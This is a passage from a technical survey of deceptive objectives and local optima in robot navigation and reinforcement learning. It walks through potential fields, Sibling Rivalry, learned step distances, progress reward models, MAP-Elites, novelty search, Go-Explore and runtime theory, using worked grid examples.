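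To get the robot out of dead ends, Koren and Borenstein had its steering program also monitor its path. When it detected a trap, a second program planned a new path from the information gathered so far. The robot also swung from side to side along walls and in narrow corridors, and they eventually abandoned potential fields.

### Fields with a single minimum

Rimon and Koditschek (1992), in *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, showed how to build fields without false minima, which they called navigation functions. Lang and Rimon (2026), in *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, give the usual form:

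$$\varphi(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)}{\left(\gamma(x)^k + \beta(x)\right)^{1/k}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the squared distance to the goal, and $\beta$ is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor is zero on the surface it describes. The field is therefore 0 at the goal and 1 on every surface.

The exponent $k$ determines whether there are traps. Lang and Rimon prove that, if $k$ is large enough, the field can level out only at the goal or very close to an obstacle. They then show that, if the obstacles don't touch each other, any level point near one is a saddle point, not a minimum. Like the balance point in front of the disc, it can't hold the robot after the slightest drift. The robot therefore reaches the goal from almost every starting position.

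The designer has to know the obstacles in advance, since $\beta$ and the bound on $k$ both contain the position and size of each one. Rimon and Koditschek write that a navigation function encodes "complete information about the freespace and goal". Their formula works directly for round obstacles. For other shapes, the designer must first find a change of coordinates that turns each obstacle into a disc or sphere. On the board, this would mean bending the map until the U became round, and a designer who can do that already knows the way round the U. Lang and Rimon note that such transformations take a lot of computation, depend heavily on the environment and are hard to extend to three dimensions. Their own work avoids them for cylinders and for some overlapping shapes.

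Other constructions also need this knowledge or restrict the shapes of obstacles. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* removes all local minima by using functions whose value at each point is the average of the values around it, but it requires a known environment. *Local Navigation Like Functions for Safe Robot Navigation in Bounded Domains* (2024) handles obstacles that the robot discovers only when it comes near them. These obstacles must be convex, which rules out pockets like the one on the board.

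### Traps without walls

In manipulation tasks, straight-line distance can fail even when nothing blocks the way. A gripper on the wrong side of a box has to go round it before it can push the box towards its target. On the way, the gripper may have to move away from both the box and the target.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues tested distance rewards on such tasks in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). A simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a target that could be in the air. The standard reward was sparse, with −1 given at every step until the object was at the target.

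Their method, hindsight experience replay (HER), lets the agent learn from failed attempts. If the arm pushes the box to the wrong place, the algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the box's final position as the target. The second copy counts as a success, so the agent learns how to move a box to that position. DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, couldn't solve any of the three tasks with the sparse reward, but it solved all of them almost perfectly when HER was added.

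They then replaced the sparse reward with a reward based on distance,

$$r = \lambda\,|g - s|^p - |g - s'|^p,$$

where $g$ is the target and $s$ and $s'$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent pays for the remaining distance at every step, and with $\lambda = 1$ it earns the reduction in distance. Neither plain DDPG nor DDPG with HER learned any of the tasks with any version of this reward. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

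In some of these experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward penalizes the agent for moving the box the wrong way before it has learned to control it. A calculation supports this. If the box is a distance $D$ from the target and a push moves it a distance $\ell$ in a random direction, the average squared distance afterwards is $D^2 + \ell^2$. Random pushes therefore make the score worse on average, wherever the box is. If the box is 30 centimetres from the target and each push moves it 10 centimetres, only about 45% of pushes bring it closer. The agent avoids the loss by leaving the box alone, much as Trott and colleagues' agent learned to stop switching pixels.

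Their other explanation is that the distance reward and the test for success measure different things. The test checks only whether the object is within a set radius of the target at the end, while the distance reward also depends on what happens before then.

The comparison with HER is the most informative part of the experiment because the same learner went from near-perfect results to none when only the reward changed. But this doesn't show that dense rewards fail in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful work on difficult manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards than the ones they tried.

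### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues keep the straight-line distance and add a correction for the trap. In their first example, a point moves along a warped circular track for five steps and receives a reward based on its final position. One part of the track comes close to the goal without leading there directly. An agent trained on distance alone settles at that spot.

To prevent this, they name a position to avoid, the anti-goal $\bar g$, and change the reward to

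$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the goal} \\ \min\left[0,\; -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\right] & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

The agent still loses points for its distance from the goal, but gets some back for its distance from the anti-goal. The total can rise above zero only at the goal, so the goal remains the best outcome. With the anti-goal on the trap, the agent on the track quickly learned to reach the goal.

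The effect is easy to calculate on the board with the U-shaped wall. Suppose the reward depends only on the cell where the agent ends up, and the anti-goal is D3, the end of the pocket. The table covers the route out of the pocket and along the top.

| Final cell | D3 | C3 | B3 | B2 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | −3.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −5.1 | −5.4 | −4.5 | −3.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
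| With anti-goal at D3 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With the anti-goal, the reward never falls on the way out. It is flat inside the pocket, then rises as far as F1, three moves from the goal.

This requires the designer to know where the trap is. A fixed anti-goal may also create new local optima of its own. Trott and colleagues therefore let the agent's own behaviour reveal the traps, in an algorithm they call Sibling Rivalry:

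1. Run the current policy twice with the same start and the same goal. The policy acts partly at random, so the two runs, called siblings, usually end in different places.
2. Recalculate the reward of each run, using the other run's final position as its anti-goal.
3. Always keep the run that ended farther from the goal. Keep the closer run only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other.
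4. Update the policy with the runs that remain, using an ordinary policy-gradient method such as PPO.

The closer run matters because training on distance would pull the policy towards the position where that run ended. If that position is a trap, the farther run is now rewarded for staying away from it.

Suppose one sibling ends at D3 and the other at B1. The run to B1 receives −2.6 instead of −5.4. If both had ended at D3, they would have received −3.0 each, so leaving the pocket now earns a higher reward than ending in the same place as the other run. But the distance between the siblings also raises the reward for the run to D3, to −0.2. Training on that run would strengthen the habit of entering the pocket, so the algorithm discards it. This works only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than 2.8 cells, the distance between the siblings' endpoints.

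Once the policy reaches the goal reliably, both siblings receive a reward of 1, so the correction no longer has any effect and the reward is sparse again.

Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in a maze of 10 by 10 units with many dead ends. The agent saw its own coordinates and those of the goal, but not the walls, and had 50 steps per episode. They trained each method five times. PPO with the plain distance reward never reached the goal, because it settled in a corridor along the top of the maze. PPO with Sibling Rivalry learned to reach the goal in all five runs. HER, which used only the sparse reward, learned to reach it in one. In the other four, it learned to reach places it had already visited, but not the goal. A method that rewards the agent for surprising observations rarely found the goal, and a related one called random network distillation never did.

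The results were similar when a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped maze. The robot failed when trained on plain distance and succeeded with Sibling Rivalry. With HER, it found the goal in three of five runs but didn't become good at reaching it. In a building task in the game Minecraft, an agent trained on plain distance stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to build the target structures with high accuracy, although Trott and colleagues didn't compare it with other remedies on this task.

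The choice of $\epsilon$ can determine whether the method works. In the point maze, small values made the agent explore too much and approach the goal slowly, while large ones let it settle in the top corridor again. In simple U-shaped mazes, the range of values that worked shrank as the arms grew longer. In the longest maze, almost every position on the way round was farther from the goal than the trap was, and the method succeeded only with a carefully chosen $\epsilon$. In the pixel task, keeping both siblings every time worked best. The designer no longer needs to know where the traps are, but may still have to try several settings.

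In these experiments, PPO escaped traps when its reward was changed and some of its runs were discarded, which is evidence that the original reward was at fault. However, the new reward works by encouraging runs to end in different places, as novelty search does, while the distance term keeps them heading for the goal. It does not measure the route to the goal any more accurately.

### Distance in steps

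A more direct remedy is to count the moves the agent would need to reach the goal. The counts for each cell on the board are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 9 | 8 | wall | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 10 (start) | 9 | 10 | 11 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| **4** | 9 | 8 | wall | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| **5** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

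D3, which was the best cell short of the goal for an agent in the pocket, now has the worst score on the board. Every cell except the goal, including D3, has a neighbour one move closer to the goal, so no local optimum remains short of it.

Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, argue for measuring distance in this way and learning it from experience. Hartikainen and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had already trained agents on such a measure. They define the dynamical distance between two states as the average number of steps a given policy takes to get from one to the other. Learning this distance requires no map. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) explains that a network can be trained to predict the number of steps between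 two states from the same episode.

The result depends on the policy that collected the data, which is poor early in training, but this need not matter. An agent that moves at random on the board takes an average of 222 steps to reach the goal from D3, 210 from B3, 193 from B1, 141 from D1 and 73 from F1. These numbers are far too high, but they decrease along the route out of the pocket.

This holds for any policy that eventually reaches the goal, on any board where each move has a fixed result. Let $T(s)$ be the average number of steps to the goal from state $s$, let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there, and let $s_a$ be the state that this action leads to. Then

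$$T(s) = 1 + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s_a).$$

The sum is an average over the next states, and it is one less than $T(s)$. At least one next state must therefore have a lower value than $s$, so the measure has no local optimum. An agent that moves toward lower values does better than the policy that produced the data, and can then collect new data with the improved policy. Hartikainen and colleagues prove, under an additional assumption, that an agent rewarded with the negative of its own dynamical distance has learned the shortest path once its policy stops changing.

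However, the exact average is hard to obtain, because a pair of states provides data only if one episode visited both. From the start of the board, a random agent needs 209 steps on average to reach the goal. If episodes end after 50 steps, most provide no data about the distance to the goal, and the ones that do are unusually lucky runs.

Hlynsson and Wiskott's experiments show the effects of such errors. They trained a network on 10,000 random moves in a grid world with two rooms. One version learned to predict the reward only for the step that reached the goal. A second, smoothed version also learned from up to 64 earlier steps, with target values that fell by 1% for each step back from the goal, so its output should reflect how many steps remain. The agent then earned extra reward for moving to states with higher predictions. Hlynsson and Wiskott designed this extra reward as a change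 in potential, a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and faded it out during training.

The smoothed version gave high values to a corner of the wrong room. In the hardest test, with four rooms and a random start and goal, extra reward from the unsmoothed version clearly helped, but the smoothed version did worse. Hlynsson and Wiskott suspect that the smoothed version pushed the agent into corners. The unsmoothed version gave a useful signal mainly once the goal was in view, so it worked more like a goal detector than a measure of distance. In the two simpler worlds, the extra reward often made no difference or slowed learning.

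### How much of the answer the distance contains

The table of moves removes the trap because it contains the solution. An agent with the table only needs to compare neighbouring cells. If every step gives a reward of −1, the best possible return from a cell is minus its number in the table. Working out these returns is the problem that reinforcement learning is supposed to solve. Filling in the table by hand means starting at the goal and working outwards through all 28 open cells.

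Andrychowicz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from practice. They write that for every task there is some reward that makes it easy, but that designing that reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task and "may in some cases not be much easier than directly scripting the policy".

The objection is strongest against exact distances, but a learner can manage with much less. An estimate that is wrong by less than half a move in every cell still leads an agent out of the pocket, and so does a single intermediate goal. If the agent heads first for B1 and then for the goal, straight-line distance takes it all the way round the wall from the start or from D3. Khatib proposed this arrangement in 1986, with a planner choosing intermediate goals and a potential field handling the movements between them. Someone still has to find B1, but that is less work than measuring the distance from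 every cell.

Learned distances also avoid part of the circle, because data from a bad policy can produce a better policy. But a learner can't work out the distance to a goal that no run has reached. If mistakes earn nothing, random presses open the ten-press lock often enough for learning to begin, but they would open a forty-press lock only about once in a trillion episodes. A designer who wants a good distance for such a task needs another source of information.

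### Progress rewards for robots

In recent work on robot learning, that information usually comes from demonstrations. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys models that estimate a robot's progress by comparing its current situation with the task. The estimate serves as a dense reward, and engineers also use it to monitor robots and to choose between actions. The demonstrations already show a route to the goal, so the model doesn't have to discover one.

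The simplest way to train such a model is to label each frame of a demonstration by its position in time, so frame 60 of 100 gets a progress value of 0.6. The model can then count a necessary movement away from the target as progress, which a measure of straight-line distance can't do.

But *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that people hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves. Suppose a demonstrator has a peg almost in its hole at frame 50, overshoots by frame 60 and is back in position at frame 70. Time-based labels give the overshoot a higher value than the good position at frame 50, so a robot may earn reward for copying the mistake. The paper instead connects the recorded states in a graph and measures the shortest path from each state to the goal. Frames 50 and 70 then lie close together, and the detour between them no longer counts as progress. The result is similar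 to the table of moves, but it covers only states near those that people have demonstrated.

Another weakness of models trained on successful demonstrations is that they see only examples in which progress rises. *Event2Reward* (2026) warns that such a model may keep predicting progress, and so keep rewarding the robot, while the robot stalls or moves backwards. The paper adds comparisons from real failed attempts. These comparisons don't require the exact amount of progress at each moment, only whether an event such as lifting a cup moved the task forwards or backwards.

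These errors can be worse than those of a reward based on straight-line distance, which is at least always highest at the goal. If a model rewards a robot more for stalling than for finishing, the reward is misspecified, and better exploration will find the wrong behaviour sooner. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives a related problem, that rewarding each increase in predicted progress can encourage an agent to wait just short of completion. *RARM* (2026) tries to limit such errors by withholding reward when the robot's situation doesn't clearly match any part of its one demonstration.

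*Robometer* (2026) tests whether predicted progress reveals failures. In its examples, the prediction drops sharply after the robot spills or drops something, levels off or wavers when the robot gets stuck, and stays low when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong instruction. These patterns show that a model can recognise failure in a recording, but a robot trained on its predictions may still get stuck in local optima, since training pushes the robot towards whatever the model overrates.

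*DenseReward* (2026) adds artificial failures to its training data to show progress falling. Its model scores each frame from 0 to 1 as the robot reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and puts it down, and the score should drop if the robot makes an irreversible mistake such as dropping the object. This describes the task more accurately, but it could recreate the trap from the box-pushing experiments, because a beginner that drops most of what it lifts may earn less reward by trying than by leaving the object on the table.

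## The view that progress and diversity should both be rewarded

A robot that leaves an object on the table because trying to lift it risks losing reward could still learn to lift it if the search kept some of the clumsy attempts and built on them. Many researchers in evolutionary computation see this as the general remedy for deception. They think the objective contains useful information that novelty search wastes. For example, on the board with the U-shaped wall, an agent in the corner at G1 had a higher novelty score than an agent at the goal. In their view, the objective does harm only when it eliminates stepping stones, so a search can keep its objective if unusual candidates survive despite low scores.

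Researchers call algorithms that work this way quality-diversity algorithms. They return a collection of solutions, each good for its kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the most popular one, MAP-Elites, partly to show designers how performance varies with the features of a solution. Mouret and Clune also recommended it for finding a single best solution, though they called their experimental data preliminary. A quality-diversity algorithm helps with deception if the best solution in its collection beats the one that an ordinary search finds.

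### What each design does with an unusual candidate

Suppose again that three earlier agents ended in the pocket at D3 and one each at C3, B3 and A3. One new agent ends at D3 and another at B1, on the way round the wall. As before, the distance reward is higher for the agent at D3 (−3.0 against −5.4), and novelty is higher for the agent at B1 (2.2 against 0). The table shows what happens when a search combines the two in different ways.

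| Design | Agent at D3 | Agent at B1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of reward and novelty | −1.5 | −1.6 | D3 wins narrowly |
| Reward and novelty as two objectives | −3.0 and 0 | −5.4 and 2.2 | Both survive |
| Minimal criterion, then novelty | passes, 0 | passes, 2.2 | B1 wins |
| Novelty and local competition | 0 and 0 | 2.2 and 1 | B1 wins |
| MAP-Elites with one cell per row | holds row 3 | holds row 1 | Both survive |

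The simplest design is a weighted sum of reward and novelty, but the outcome depends on the weights. Here B1 wins only if reward gets less than about 47% of the total weight. With a deeper pocket, that share would have to be lower, because the gap in reward would grow while B1's novelty stayed the same.

Treating reward and novelty as separate objectives removes the need to choose a weight between them. The search discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. An agent at C1 would replace one at B1 because it has the same novelty and a higher reward, −4.5. This does no harm, since C1 is further along the same route. However, the search also keeps useless candidates. An agent in the corner at A1 has the lowest reward on the board, but the search would keep it because it is more novel than an agent at B1 or C1. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity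 Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, give MOLE, a 2013 algorithm, as an example of this design.

A minimal criterion is a standard that every candidate must meet before it can reproduce, and those that meet it are selected for novelty. In the table, an agent passes if it ends no farther from the goal than it started. This rule excludes A1 and leaves the whole route round the wall open. Requiring agents to end within 5.0 cells of the goal would instead have removed B2 and B1, along with their mirror images below, and closed both routes.

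With local competition, a candidate competes only against others that behave like it. Lehman and Stanley's version, as Qian and colleagues describe it, counts how many of a candidate's nearest neighbours score worse than it, and treats this count and novelty as two objectives. The agent at B1 has its nearest neighbours at A3, B3 and C3, and beats the one at A3. The new agent at D3 beats none of its three nearest neighbours, because they are also at D3.

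### MAP-Elites on the board

MAP-Elites turns local competition into a fixed map. The designer chooses one or more dimensions of behaviour and divides them into cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create some random candidates, run each one, and record its fitness and its behaviour.
2. Put each candidate into the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell already has an occupant, keep the one with the higher fitness, called the elite.
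3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its elite and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy, place it by the same rule, and go back to step 3.

The choice in step 3 doesn't depend on fitness, so the elite of a poor cell produces as many offspring as the elite of a good one.

The board needs only a very small archive, with one cell for each of the five rows. Fitness is minus the distance from an agent's final position to the goal. The search begins with one agent at A3, and each mutation moves the final position by one square. The table shows one possible run, omitting rows 4 and 5 because they mirror rows 2 and 1.

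| Accepted change | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | A3 (−6.0) |
| A3 to B3 | empty | empty | B3 (−5.0) |
| B3 to B2 | empty | B2 (−5.1) | B3 (−5.0) |
| B3 to C3 to D3 | empty | B2 (−5.1) | D3 (−3.0) |
| B2 to B1 | B1 (−5.4) | B2 (−5.1) | D3 (−3.0) |
| B1 along the top to F1 | F1 (−2.2) | B2 (−5.1) | D3 (−3.0) |
| F1 to F2 | F1 (−2.2) | F2 (−1.4) | D3 (−3.0) |
| F2 to F3 | F1 (−2.2) | F2 (−1.4) | F3 (−1.0) |
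| F3 to G3 | F1 (−2.2) | F2 (−1.4) | G3 (0, the goal) |

The agent at B2 survives, although the one at D3 scores two points more, because they are in different rows. Rewarding fitness is still useful because it moves the elite of row 1 along the top of the wall towards the goal, and eventually removes the agent in the pocket once a better one appears in the same row.

The search depends partly on luck at the beginning. In one run out of nine, the first agent moves right twice before any copy moves up or down. The only elite is then at C3, inside the pocket, and the other rows stay empty permanently.

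An archive with one cell for each of the seven columns always fails. The best agents that the search can find in the first four columns are at A3, B3, C3 and D3. The search rejects B2 and B1 because B3 scores higher. Column E lies behind the wall, and no single mutation of these four agents reaches it. The extra cells don't help because they separate agents by column rather than by row.

At the other extreme, the designer could give every open square on the board its own cell. The search would then fill in the map without ever getting stuck, but fitness would never affect which agent a cell kept, because agents in the same cell would always have the same score.

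MAP-Elites needs a large number of evaluations to fill its map, as Vassiliades and Mouret note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). When the same candidate scores differently from run to run, the algorithm also tends to keep candidates that scored well once by luck, a weakness that *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) discusses.

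### Adding novelty to evolution strategies

Conti and colleagues wanted to keep both signals when training networks much larger than those in the early novelty search experiments. Their humanoid's network has about 167,000 weights. Plain evolution strategies (ES) makes thousands of slightly altered copies of such a network in each generation, runs them all, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Conti and colleagues replaced this score with a mixture of reward and novelty. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\epsilon_i$ for the random alteration in copy $i$, the update is

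$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, w f_i + (1 - w) N_i \,\right] \epsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the reward of the copy, $N_i$ is its novelty, $n$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The algorithm first converts rewards and novelties into ranks, so their different scales don't matter.

The weight $w$ sets how much the search follows reward rather than novelty. With $w = 0$ it follows novelty alone, and with $w = 0.5$ it weights both equally. An adaptive version starts with $w = 1$, which is plain ES. It lowers $w$ by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and raises it by 0.05 after each new best. All three versions train five networks with a shared archive, and give more updates to the networks whose behaviour is most novel.

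The humanoid had two tasks. On open ground, its reward depended on how far it travelled in any direction, and on its posture, energy use and force of impact. In the three-sided enclosure, only distance travelled forwards earned reward. In both tasks, novelty was measured by comparing the humanoid's final positions. The table gives the median of the best rewards from ten runs. Each row uses a different reward, so figures are comparable only within a row.

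| Task | Plain ES | Novelty only | Equal weights | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Three-sided enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

Novelty alone got the humanoid past the enclosure, but slowly, because it explored in every direction. Splitting the weight equally between reward and novelty nearly doubled the distance the humanoid travelled. The adaptive version first walked into the enclosure, as plain ES did, but got out as the weight on novelty grew.

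Exploration can lower performance when there is no trap to escape. On open ground, the version with equal weights ended 17% below plain ES, while the adaptive version did about as well as plain ES, with no statistically significant difference.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding novelty, because the new versions also trained five networks, while plain ES trained only one. When some of the five were stuck in the enclosure, others could explore around it. Conti and colleagues think both changes helped, and left separating their effects to later work.

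The adaptive version can also react too slowly. In Seaquest, plain ES never learned to come up for air and stopped at 960 points. Equal weights raised the median to 2,329.7, but the adaptive version stayed at 960. Training lasted 200 generations, which allowed at most four reductions in the reward's weight, so it was still 80% at the end. When Conti and colleagues adjusted the weight every 10 generations instead, the adaptive version did as well as equal weights.

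Conti and colleagues tested 12 Atari games, with five runs per method. Plain ES got stuck early in five of the games, and equal weights gave a higher median score in all five. The improvement was large in Seaquest and Frostbite, moderate in Q\*Bert and under 4% in Beam Rider and Freeway. In six other games, where ES showed no sign of getting stuck, equal weights lowered the score. To measure novelty, they compared the contents of the console's memory, 128 numbers at each time step. Nobody designed these numbers to describe behaviour, so a rough description can be good enough when the search also follows the reward.

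In the twelfth game, Montezuma's Revenge, every version scored zero.

### Policies that vary from run to run

An agent that acts partly at random may end up in different places on different runs, so a single end point can describe it badly. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one policy's outcomes would have to be moved to turn them into another's.

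Their algorithm, Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies, makes altered copies of a network like plain ES. It scores a copy by

$$(1 - \beta)\,(R_k - R) + \beta\, W_k,$$

where $R_k - R$ is the copy's gain in reward over the current policy, $W_k$ is the Wasserstein distance between their behaviours, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A copy can therefore earn credit for behaving differently from the current policy even if its reward is lower.

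They tested it on two tasks that put a barrier between the agent and its goal and penalized the agent at every step for its remaining distance from the goal. One agent was a point moving on a plane. The other was a four-legged robot that also had to learn to walk. In the robot task, the barrier kept plain ES from learning even to walk forwards. Over five runs per method, Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies was the only method to reach the goal on both tasks, outperforming methods that included Conti and colleagues' version with equal weights.

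Pacchiano and colleagues defined the point's behaviour as its final state, and the four-legged robot's as the total reward still to come at each time step. The second choice is surprising, because a search that measured novelty by fitness solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. But a record of reward over time contains much more information than a final score. Two robots that stop equally far from the goal have different records if one walked straight at the wall and the other set off round it.

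### Go-Explore

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Ecoffet and colleagues blame two problems for the poor results of exploration bonuses on such games.

They call one of them detachment. A bonus for unfamiliar states shrinks as the agent visits them. Suppose an agent explores half of one maze, wanders by chance into another and uses up the bonuses there. The unexplored half of the first maze still offers a bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonuses along the path to it, and its network may have forgotten the way.

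The other problem is derailment. To explore beyond a distant state, an agent must first get back to it, but the random noise in its actions can push it off course. If the way back takes 100 exact actions and noise has a 5% chance of changing each one, the agent arrives only about once in 170 attempts.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by storing the states it has reached. Its archive resembles that of MAP-Elites, except that each cell holds a situation in the game and a way of getting there:

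1. Choose a cell from the archive. Cells that the search has rarely visited, or that recently led to new ones, have a higher chance, but every cell keeps some chance.
2. Return to the stored situation without any random actions.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add every new cell that comes up. If the search finds a better way to reach a known cell, replace the stored one.

Small penalties can't trap this search the way they trap an ordinary learner. In Pitfall, an agent that loses a few points while entering an unknown room still fills a new cell, and the search can later continue from that cell.

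Ecoffet and colleagues had to decide which screens belong to the same cell, and they used two definitions. The simple one shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a few brightness levels, and treats identical images as one cell. It uses no knowledge of the game, although the team searched for the image size and brightness levels that worked best. The other definition uses the character's position, the room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the rooms where the character found the keys it is holding. Hand-written programs extract this information from the screen.

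With the simple cells, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. With the informed cells it averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million. On Pitfall, no earlier algorithm had scored above zero under comparable conditions. Go-Explore with informed cells averaged 59,494 points, and its best run came close to the game's maximum of 112,000.

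These scores depend on help that a robot in the real world would not have. During the search, the game was deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result. The program could also return to a stored situation by resetting the simulator instead of playing its way back. The search produced a list of actions that works only if nothing varies, so the team then trained a neural network to imitate the best runs in a game with some randomness, and tested that network. The team states that its claims assume deterministic training is allowed.

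But access to the simulator doesn't explain the whole result. UCT, a strong planning method, scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge even when it can plan inside the game's emulator, because there are too many sequences of actions to try. Go-Explore avoids trying most of them by continuing from one representative of each cell.

### What theorists have proved

Qian and colleagues compare MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that holds the same number of solutions and mutates them in the same way. The only difference is that a new solution in MAP-Elites competes only with the occupant of its own cell, while in the ordinary algorithm it replaces the worst solution in the whole population if it scores higher.

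A small version of their main example has 60 towns. Each of 21 northern towns has a road to each of 39 southern towns, which makes 819 roads. A planner can station inspectors in up to 21 towns, and inspectors cover every road that leaves their town. The best plan uses all 21 northern towns and covers every road. A plan with 21 southern towns covers only $21 \times 21 = 441$ roads.

The southern plan is a local optimum. If $i$ of its inspectors move north, the plan covers

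$$441 - 3i + i^2$$

roads. Moving one or two inspectors lowers the total to 439, moving three restores it to 441, and only with four does it rise, to 445. An algorithm that holds nothing but southern plans must therefore change eight towns at once to make progress.

MAP-Elites can get around this gap if it has one cell for each number of inspectors. A single inspector covers 39 roads from a northern town and 21 from a southern town, so the one-inspector cell keeps the northern plan. Two northern towns cover 78 roads, more than any other pair. The search adds one northern town at a time until it reaches the best plan, which replaces the southern plan in the last cell. An ordinary search would discard the plans with few inspectors because they cover few roads.

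The general theorem covers any problem in which adding an item never lowers the score and helps less the more items there already are. With $n$ items to choose from and room for $k$, MAP-Elites reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible score, about 63%, in an expected time on the order of

$$n^2(\log n + k).$$

In the example with the towns, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time on average to exceed a share just above one half. Qian and colleagues prove a similar contrast for set cover, where the task is to cover every element using sets with the lowest total weight.

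But the average isn't typical, because most runs should never come near the southern plan. By the formula above, once a full plan includes two northern towns, moving more inspectors north improves it, and a random choice of 21 towns contains about seven northern ones. The proof relies on the very rare run that starts with one southern plan among otherwise invalid plans and then fills its population with copies of it. For large enough $n$, the escape takes so long that this rare case makes the average exponential. With the proportions used here, the lower bound on the average doesn't exceed one evaluation until there are about $10^{16}$ towns. The theorem shows that objective-only selection can fail where a map succeeds, but not that it fails often.

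The result also depends in large part on the choice of cells. Defining cells by the number of inspectors lets MAP-Elites imitate the greedy method, which adds the most useful item at each step and already has the same guarantee.

Grouping strings by their number of ones can also help a search escape the trap function. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) studies a simple form of MAP-Elites that keeps the best bit string found for each number of ones. In a 100-bit trap, each additional one lowers the score until the string reaches the goal of all ones, but the algorithm keeps the new string because it belongs to a different cell. To advance, the search only has to pick the string with the most ones and flip one of its zeros. Starting from all zeros, it reaches the goal in at most about 142,000 evaluations on average, whereas the (1+1) EA needs $100^{100}$. This works because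 the number of ones happens to measure progress from the decoy to the goal. If the goal were an unknown string, counting ones would give no such path.

### When the dimensions are wrong

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, measured how much the description of behaviour matters. A simulated robot had to get through a maze in which the best route first leads away from the goal. They ran MAP-Elites with three different descriptions, using up to one million evaluations per run.

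| What the cells describe | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot's final position | Solved within 200,000 evaluations |
| Average readings of its distance sensors | Solved after about 900,000 |
| How often its bumpers touched a wall | Ineffective |

The bumper result resembles the failure of the column archive. Robots in different parts of a maze can touch the walls equally often and so share a cell. A robot in a dead end near the goal can then eliminate one on the correct route.

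With a good description, MAP-Elites clearly outperformed objective-only search. Over 20 runs, a plain genetic algorithm had a median score of −12.1, where 0 means reaching the goal, while MAP-Elites with final positions had a median of 0. In another maze with a four-legged robot, the medians were −15.8 for the genetic algorithm and −15.9 for TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method. A version of MAP-Elites that also uses gradients had a median of −3.8, so it got much farther but usually did not reach the goal.

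A good description doesn't help if the search relies too heavily on fitness to choose where to look. Coiffard and colleagues also tested JEDi, which uses a map like MAP-Elites' but concentrates on regions where a statistical model predicts high fitness. In the first maze, some JEDi runs found the goal quickly, while others never escaped the trap. JEDi's median score was −11.9, hardly better than the genetic algorithm's.

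They mainly study AURORA, which learns its own description of robots' behavior. A neural network compresses each robot's sensor readings into a few numbers, and the search compares robots by these numbers. In the first maze, AURORA reached the goal in almost all runs, but it needed about 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites did using final positions. The designer no longer has to choose the dimensions, although the sensor readings must still contain the relevant information.

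Learned descriptions can be skewed by early candidates, which tend to be stuck in the same few places. The network learns to distinguish minor variations of failure and may then squeeze new behaviours into a small part of the map. Coiffard and colleagues countered this by periodically deleting the archive except for a random 5% and the best candidate. In the first maze, this significantly reduced the number of evaluations AURORA needed, even though it deleted stepping stones.

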